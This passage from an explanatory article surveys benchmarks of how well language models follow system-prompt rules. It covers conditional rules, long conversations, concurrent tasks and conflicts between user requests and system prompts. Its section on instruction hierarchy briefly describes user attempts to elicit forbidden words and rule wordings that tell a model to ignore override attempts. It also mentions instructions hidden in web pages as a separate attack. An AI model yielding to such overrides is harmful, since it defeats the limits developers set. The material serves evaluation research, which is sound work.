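His follow-up, *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load*, appeared in November and changed the interpretation of this result. Another researcher, Dipankar Sarkar, had reanalysed the published data and found that the model often changed words that no rule mentioned. Kutomanov then separated three kinds of error: losing track of the position in the text, making a wrong replacement, and applying a rule to the wrong word (a "misfire").

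The October test mostly measured how well the model copies long nonsense text. At most 16% of the failures it counted were wrong replacements at the right place in the text. Most of the others happened because the model skipped or repeated lines, or because the old method could no longer match its answer to the original. Where GPT-4o mini kept its place in the text, it broke a rule only about 5% of the time.

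The November paper covers seven models. It defines a model's capacity as the number of rules at which its chance of replacing a word correctly drops to 50%, counting only words where the model has kept its place. The last column compares the odds of a wrong replacement when every word needs replacing with the odds when very few do.

| Model | Capacity at 50% correct (rules) | Change in the odds of a wrong replacement |
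|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36.4 | 5.6 times higher |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 34.3 | 69 times higher |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 23.5 | 1.2 times higher |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 18.8 | 78 times lower |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 17.0 | 3.3 times higher |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 14.6 | 6 times lower |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 10.0 | No change |

GPT-4o mini has about the same capacity in both papers, but this is a coincidence, because the October figure was for 95% correct and included the copying errors. It is the oldest model in the table but has the highest capacity, which suggests that the test doesn't measure how well a model follows instructions in ordinary use.

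Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, at the bottom of the table, has a capacity of only 10, even though Kutomanov reports that the number of rules hardly affected how well it carried them out within the range he tested. All seven models did worse on rules further down the list, which may account for much of the low figure. Separating the three kinds of error seems more useful than ranking the models, because a developer whose assistant breaks a rule would want to know whether it forgot the rule, misapplied it or lost track of the task.

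### Rules that apply only sometimes

In almost every experiment described here, all the rules apply at once, so an essay with 80 rules has to satisfy all 80. But most rules in an assistant's prompt apply only in certain conversations. Claude's published prompt has instructions on song lyrics, signs of an overdose and drawings of famous characters, and none of these apply when a user wants help with a spreadsheet. Only a small part of the prompt, such as the rules on tone, length and banned words, applies to nearly every reply.

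Counting only the rules that apply in a conversation greatly changes the estimated chance that a model obeys them all. In a hypothetical prompt with 200 rules, suppose 10 always apply and each of the other 190 applies in 2% of conversations. On average, about 14 rules apply at once. If the model obeys each of them 99% of the time, it obeys all 14 in 87% of cases. The same calculation with all 200 rules gives 13%.

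A prompt's word count is also a poor measure of how many rules a model must follow. Tool definitions take up most of the words in the leaked Claude prompts, and many of these definitions describe what a function does without restricting the reply. The instructions in *AGENTIF* (2025), a test built from those of real agents, average 1,723 words but only about 12 constraints.

People can count the rules in the same prompt differently. "Don't swear unless the user does, and then only rarely" could be one rule or three. A model obeys a ban on reproducing lyrics in every conversation where lyrics don't come up, and including those conversations would push per-rule compliance towards 100% without showing whether the ban works.

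Rules that don't apply may still do harm, because the model can fail to recognise that they are irrelevant. Kutomanov's replacement rules have a very simple condition, since each applies only where its word occurs, yet misfires happened even with a single rule. In a chat assistant, the equivalent would be giving a crisis-line number in a reply about a sad film. Benchmarks in which every rule always applies can't detect this kind of error.

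His results don't show whether idle rules hurt a model's performance less than active ones. When every word needed replacing, the odds of a wrong replacement rose in some models and fell in others. All seven models lost their place in the text more often, but this may not apply to an assistant answering a question, since it isn't copying a text word for word.

There are other reasons to expect better results in a real assistant. The rules in these tests are arbitrary, such as leaving out the letter "e", which no model would do unless told to. Many rules in a system prompt describe things the model has learned to do anyway, as Anthropic's tests of Claude without a prompt show. The perfect-response rate also counts every breach equally, although giving precise diet figures to someone with an eating disorder matters far more than a stray exclamation mark. For a rule as serious as the one on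 diet figures, a developer needs the compliance rate for that rule in the conversations where it applies.

Harada and colleagues say they didn't test conditional instructions. To test how these affect other rules, researchers could take ten rules that always apply and that a program can check, add 0, 50 or 200 rules whose conditions the user's request doesn't meet, and measure compliance with the original ten. A second version could add the same amount of irrelevant text instead, to separate the effect of the extra rules from the effect of length. If compliance fell, each rare rule would slightly weaken the common ones in every conversation, whereas if it stayed the same, a prompt's many special cases would have little effect beyond the tokens they use.

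## Tests with realistic prompts, long conversations and conflicting instructions

Most of those experiments gave a model an artificial list of rules and a single task. Other studies from 2025 and 2026 use conditions closer to deployment, such as the prompts of real agents, conversations of up to 50 turns, or users who ask for something the prompt forbids.

### Prompts from working agents

*AGENTIF* uses the system prompts of 50 agents. Forty, including well-known agents such as Cursor and Manus, came from public GitHub repositories, one of which is a collection of product prompts. The other ten came from business software with around 200 daily users. GPT-4o drafted about 20 user requests for each agent, and people rewrote them to resemble real ones. This produced 707 test cases containing 8,415 rules.

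A program, a judge model (GPT-4o) or both checked whether the response followed each rule. The researchers scored a conditional rule only if the request met its condition.

QwQ-32B had the highest perfect-response rate, at 27.2%, and o1-mini had the highest per-rule compliance, at 59.8%. The relationship between these two measures differs from that in the tests with artificial rules. If o1-mini had obeyed each of 12 rules independently 59.8% of the time, only about 0.2% of its responses would have been perfect, but 26.9% were. Failures must therefore have been concentrated in certain test cases. Prompts with many rules also count for more in the per-rule average, while the perfect responses probably came mostly from short prompts. Almost no response from any model was perfect when the instructions were longer than 6,000 words.

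Conditional rules were much harder to follow than plain ones. The model o1-mini obeyed 59.8% of plain rules but only 37.5% of conditional rules whose conditions were met. The researchers took the conditional rules that four models had broken, deleted the conditions and ran the cases again. The models obeyed in over 30% of these cases, and the researchers count those as failures to notice that the condition applied. This share may be somewhat too high, since rewording a rule can change the result for other reasons. The test also can't detect when a model applies a rule whose condition isn't met, because those rules aren't scored.

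About a quarter of the test cases contained rules about other rules, such as which of two instructions takes priority. Models did worst when such a rule told them to follow only one of several other rules. Rules about tools were also difficult, and o1-mini obeyed 43.2% of them. The most common errors were using a forbidden tool and failing to use a required one.

### Why GPT-5 scored much higher on another test

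For *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), experts wrote 1,645 conversations, each with a checklist of up to 20 criteria for the last response. A response passes only if it meets every criterion. Of these conversations, 507 test whether the model follows a system prompt with rules on matters such as tone, length, language and safety. These 507 average 11 turns and 9.8 criteria.

The table shows the percentage of responses that met every criterion, with reasoning switched on for models that have it. GPT-5 averaged 77.9% over the three types of task, but only 72.8% on system prompts.

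| Model | System prompt | One complex message | Instructions from earlier turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.8% | 86.9% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.3% | 83.4% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.5% | 78.5% | 67.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.4% | 72.1% | 57.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 53.8% | 75.9% | 61.8% |

The system-prompt scores are low partly because those conversations have the longest checklists. If failures are independent, GPT-5's score of 72.8% means it meets each criterion about 97% of the time. Its score of 73.9% on instructions from earlier turns means it meets each criterion only 95% of the time, because those checklists are shorter, with an average of six criteria.

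GPT-5's 72.8% is far above the best model's 27.2% in *AGENTIF*, even though He and colleagues made their test harder by keeping only conversations in which a model had failed. GPT-5 is newer than any model in *AGENTIF*, but that can't fully explain the gap, because GPT-4.1 came out a month before *AGENTIF* and still scored 59.4% on the later test.

The rules themselves probably matter more. The agents' prompts are full of tool specifications and conditions, and GPT-4o extracted the rules from text that nobody wrote for a test. In the newer test, the same expert wrote both the prompt and the checklist, and was asked to make each criterion easy to verify. No model appears in both sets of results, so they can't separate the effect of the prompts from that of the models.

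The judges also differ. He and colleagues used o3-mini, which had an F1 score of 0.723 (1 is perfect) for agreement with human graders on a similar set of responses. Such errors have a large effect on scores that require a response to meet every criterion. If a judge wrongly failed 2% of criteria, a model that never broke a rule would score 82% when each response had ten criteria.

Neither set of results includes a model released in 2026. The tests of conflicting instructions described below are more recent.

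### Long conversations

A rule that a model follows in its first reply may have less effect by the thirtieth. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) measured this in 1,400 simulated conversations of 50 turns each. The rules came from real chats and included a ban on pronouns and a request for snarky replies. Another model wrote the users' questions, based on descriptions of 200 imaginary people and their daily activities. A response counted as successful only if it followed every rule in force at that turn.

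The table shows how much the success rate fell from the first turn to the last. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was the best of the eleven models.

| How the user gave the rules | Average drop, all models | Drop for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One rule at the start | 26% | Up to 12% |
| Three rules at the start | 38% | 25% |
| One rule at the start, two more added later | 63% | 40% |
| Rules added and replaced at random | 27% | 9% |

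The paper's abstract reports only that accuracy with a single rule fell by more than 11%, which is close to the best model's drop and much smaller than the average.

The 63% drop overstates the effect of conversation length, because it compares a first turn with one rule to a last turn with three. But adding rules gradually did make them harder to follow, since models did worse once all three applied than when they had received three at the start.

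The judge, GPT-oss-120B, was also strict. In a trial, it failed 11.5% of the responses that other models had written to comply with a rule, though some of those may have broken it. This strictness lowers the scores at every turn, so it doesn't explain why they fell during the conversation.

All the rules were in the user's messages, and by the end of the conversation some models could no longer process its start. A system prompt can't be lost in the same way, because the app sends it again with every message. But success also fell by 27% on average when the user added and replaced rules at random, even though every active rule had appeared within the previous 15 turns, so losing the start of the conversation isn't the only cause of the decline.

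When a new rule replaced an old one, compliance returned to about its initial level but then fell faster than before. This suggests that models follow a rule more closely when it was stated recently. MMMT-IF, an earlier test that Kutomanov describes, provides stronger evidence. Users gave up to six rules over 20 turns, and average per-rule compliance fell from 81% to 64%. Repeating all the rules at the end of the input raised compliance by 22.3 percentage points.

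Anthropic may have had a similar reason for the reminder it can send Claude during long conversations. It hasn't published a measurement of how much the reminder helps.

### Rules alongside a demanding task

A model may also break a rule because it is working on a difficult task. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, took 90 short writing tasks with a formatting rule, such as an essay in capital letters, and added a second task to each. The second task was a trivia question, one or more arithmetic problems, or an article to summarise. Programs checked the results for three models.

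Compliance fell in every case, by 1 to 20 percentage points. The model o4-mini followed 86.1% of the rules without a second task and 66.7% when it also had to solve five arithmetic problems.

Compliance fell most for rules about the end of a response. When Mittal added one arithmetic problem, DeepSeek-V3.1's compliance with a rule to finish on an exact phrase fell by 50 points, while compliance with bans on particular words didn't fall at all. Mittal compares this to human memory, since people forget to do something later more easily than they forget a rule they apply constantly. But there were only six test items for each kind of rule. The program would also fail a model that ended the essay with the phrase and then answered the arithmetic problem, which is a reasonable way to respond.

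If the pattern holds for chat assistants, it should affect bans on words like "honestly" less than rules such as Anthropic's instruction to end a one-sided argument with the opposing views.

In another version, Mittal put the rule under a heading in capitals and ended the prompt with "Remember to follow ALL of my formatting instructions above." Compliance rose to between 90% and 100%, often higher than it had been without a second task. But this version also left out the original writing task, so the model had to answer only the added question, and its responses to single questions were around half as long. The improvement therefore can't all be credited to the reminder.

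A smaller experiment by Mittal better isolates the effect of the final sentence. Its prompts had up to five formatting rules and either included or omitted the reminder. The reminder raised the rate of perfect responses by an average of 5.8 percentage points in o4-mini, 2.5 in Llama 3.3 and 1.7 in DeepSeek-V3.1. The effect ranged from a gain of 25 points to a loss of 20, but each group had only ten prompts, so much of that variation could be chance.

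A general reminder probably helps a little. Repeating the rules themselves seems to help much more, at least when they were originally scattered through a long conversation, as in MMMT-IF. A developer with a system prompt of several thousand words would have to choose which rules to repeat.

The rules also made the second task harder. On one arithmetic problem at a time, o4-mini's accuracy fell from 93% to 86% with a formatting rule. Mittal reports a fall from 93% to 27%, but the 27% is for three problems at a time.

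### When the user asks for something else

A user who means no harm can still ask for something that the system prompt rules out. Someone might ask a bank's chatbot for a recipe when the bank has limited it to questions about accounts. Deliberate attacks, such as instructions hidden in a web page, are a separate problem, and a model that handles ordinary conflicts well may still be vulnerable to them.

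*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, ranks instructions from the company that made the model highest, followed by those from the app's developer, the user and any tools. The model should start with all possible responses and keep only those that satisfy the highest-ranking instructions. It should then narrow these down using each lower-ranking source in turn, ignoring a source's instructions if they would leave no acceptable responses.

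If a developer requires replies in French and the user asks for three sentences, the model can satisfy both by writing three sentences in French. If the user asks for three sentences in English, no response can satisfy both, and under the formula as written, the model would ignore the whole request, including the length. Guo and colleagues explain that the model should ignore only the conflicting instructions, so the sensible result is still three sentences in French.

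The formula also assumes that the model can distinguish fixed rules from defaults that the user may change. Many rules in a chat assistant's prompt are defaults. For example, Anthropic's rule against swearing has an exception for users who ask for it, so Claude can swear on request without breaking the hierarchy. When the prompt doesn't state whether a rule is a default, the model has to guess.

On OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5-Mini correctly resolved 84% of conflicts between system and user instructions, and 95% after extra training on conflicts that a program could grade. For conflicts between system and developer instructions, the rate stayed at 86%. The extra training also made the model slightly worse in comparisons of ordinary chat responses and on a measure of the style that users prefer.

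McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), who work for the AI security company HiddenLayer, tested a wider range of models in *IH-Benchmark*. In 499 of their test cases, the user's request conflicts with the system prompt. Some requests are direct, such as asking the model to say a forbidden word. Others are indirect, such as asking for "a couple of examples" when the word "example" is forbidden.

Across 32 models and settings, models followed the system prompt in an average of 84.6% of cases where the user's request conflicted with it. The average was 96.6% when the request was compatible with the system prompt.

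The researchers also tried three wordings of each rule. The first only states the rule. The second also tells the model to ignore attempts to override it and closes some loopholes, and the third adds the exact refusal the model should give. The table shows overall compliance, followed by compliance with each wording when the user asked directly.

| Model | All conflicts | Plain rule | Reinforced rule | Reinforced, with exact refusal |
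|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 98.4% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95.6% | 93.5% | 100% | 99.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 91.9% | 98.8% | 95.8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 96.4% | 96.1% | 98.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.3% | 86.8% | 98.8% | 93.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 70.1% | 88.6% | 41.1% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 33.1% | 70.6% | 82.0% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 78.3% | 93.2% | 85.0% |

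Reinforcing the rule raised average compliance by almost 15 points, which supports Anthropic's habit of addressing likely excuses within a rule. Responses in the last column also had to contain the exact refusal, so the lower average there doesn't necessarily mean that more models broke the original rule. DeepSeek V3.1 may have refused in its own words.

The type of rule also made a large difference. Models kept to permitted topics and opinions in 93.8% of cases. They obeyed a ban on one tool 89.5% of the time, but a ban on all tools only 53.2%.

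Programs produce most of these scores. For the rest, McCauley and colleagues used judge models with detailed instructions. They compared the judges' decisions with human labels on 300 responses and found no disagreements. Such checks are especially important in tests with conflicting instructions, because a judge can make the same mistake as the model it is grading. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) reports that judge models choosing between two responses tend to prefer the one that obeys the user and breaks the system prompt. On examples from one older set of conflicts, most judges did significantly worse than random guessing.

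The prompts in these tests are much simpler than those of deployed assistants. Many of the cases from McCauley and colleagues have a one-line description of the assistant and a single rule, while the rest describe a business, such as a shop or a health service, in more detail. A model that follows one rule despite a conflicting request might do worse when that rule is one of hundreds.

### Why researchers disagree about stability

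The review by Neumann and colleagues includes papers that disagree about whether system prompts have stable effects. Several report that ranking instructions, or stating priorities explicitly, helps a model behave consistently. Some of these found that the effects carried over to new subjects or lasted through longer conversations.

Other papers report that models resolve conflicts between instructions with only moderate accuracy and sometimes follow the lower-ranking instruction more reliably than the higher-ranking one. Some found that instructions lost their effect over several turns, or that results changed with the order of the rules. Responses also became less stable with more guidelines, conflicting guidelines, or certain social cues in the user's message.

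Neumann and colleagues collected these claims in a search of papers from 2022 to 2025 but did not test them. Newer measurements suggest that many of the claims could be true at once. In the test by McCauley and colleagues, compliance ranged from 60% to 98% depending on the model, and a few extra clauses raised Qwen 3's score from 33% to 71%. Careful researchers who chose different models or wordings could easily have reached opposite conclusions.

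Newer models are probably less unstable. GPT-5.4 obeyed the system prompt in 98.3% of conflicts, compared with 90.8% for GPT-5.2. The evidence on long conversations is less encouraging, though it comes mainly from smaller or open-weight models.

Neumann and colleagues warn of a "compliance illusion", in which a prompt appears to meet a policy but the model's behaviour doesn't. They point out that the US guidance on buying AI for federal agencies mentions system prompts in several places, but not in its section on model evaluations. A draft guide from Singapore proposes testing how system prompts affect behaviour such as disclosing data.

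### Testing an assistant against its own prompt

None of the studies described so far checks a deployed chat assistant, rule by rule, against the full prompt it runs on. *AGENTIF* comes closest in its choice of prompts, but it tests them without the products' surrounding software and on models the products may not use. Anthropic ran tests with the app's prompt but scored the responses for safety and fairness, so the results don't show which lines the model followed. Willison tested the live app by asking for a birthday banner, but this covered only one instruction and he tried it only once.

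A full test would need the exact text the model receives, including the tool definitions and the blocks for each feature, so only the developer could run it. Outsiders could run a partial test with the published prompt or a leaked copy, but they would have to rebuild the tools.

The testers would also need to know when each rule applies. *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) explains that a response alone can't show whether a model followed a conditional rule. If a reply doesn't mention a crisis line, the model may have ignored the rule, or there may have been no crisis. Shergadwala calls this "counterfactual blindness" and leaves conditional rules out of the study. Leaving them out of a test of a chat assistant would exclude most of the prompt.

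People can instead write test conversations and decide in advance whether the rule applies to each one. To test Anthropic's rule about diet figures, half of the conversations could involve users who show signs of disordered eating, and the other half healthy users who ask how much to eat while training for a marathon. The first half would measure how often Claude fails to apply the rule when it should, and the second how often it applies the rule unnecessarily.

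Programs should score the rules they can check, such as banned words and length limits. Shergadwala had judge models repeatedly check the output of two human-resources applications, and their verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time. But when a rule involved counting words, the most common explanation appeared in as few as 19% of the runs, because the judges kept giving different counts. So a judge may give the same verdict every time without counting correctly.

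High compliance also doesn't prove that the model is following the prompt, because it may have learned the behaviour in training and do the same thing without the rule. To address this, Canaverde and colleagues tested each rule before including it in their test. They had small models answer 100 questions without seeing the rule, and kept the rule only if at least 70% of the answers broke it.

A developer can't justify removing a rule just because the model usually follows it anyway, but can measure the rule's effect by testing the prompt with and without it. Suppose Claude avoids opening with praise in 96% of its replies with the full prompt, and in 90% when the developer removes only that rule. The rule then prevents 60% of the failures that occur without it, reducing them from 10% to 4% of replies. If both figures were 96%, the rule would have no visible effect in that test.

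The developer would also need to remove related rules together, such as the Fable 5.1 prompt's two instructions to reply concisely. The same was true of the lines behind Grok's posts in July 2025.

Testers could also change a detail in the prompt to see whether a model is following an instruction or acting from habit. For example, they could replace the skateboarding axolotl in the Fable 5.1 prompt with a pelican and ask for the birthday banner again. If Claude offers a pelican, it is using the prompt, but if it still offers an axolotl, it probably learned that answer in training. Outsiders could try this through the API with the published prompt. The same method would work for other harmless details, such as which word is banned or which of two suitable helplines the prompt names.

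Such a test would be large but affordable. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from 90% to 96%, a developer would need about 280 conversations with the rule and 280 without it. For 200 rules, that is 112,000 conversations. If each had a single message and a prompt as long as the leaked copy for Fable 5.1, processing the prompt for all of them would cost a little over $2,000 at Anthropic's cached prices. Writing and grading the replies would cost extra, as would longer conversations. Rules against rare failures would need far more conversations.
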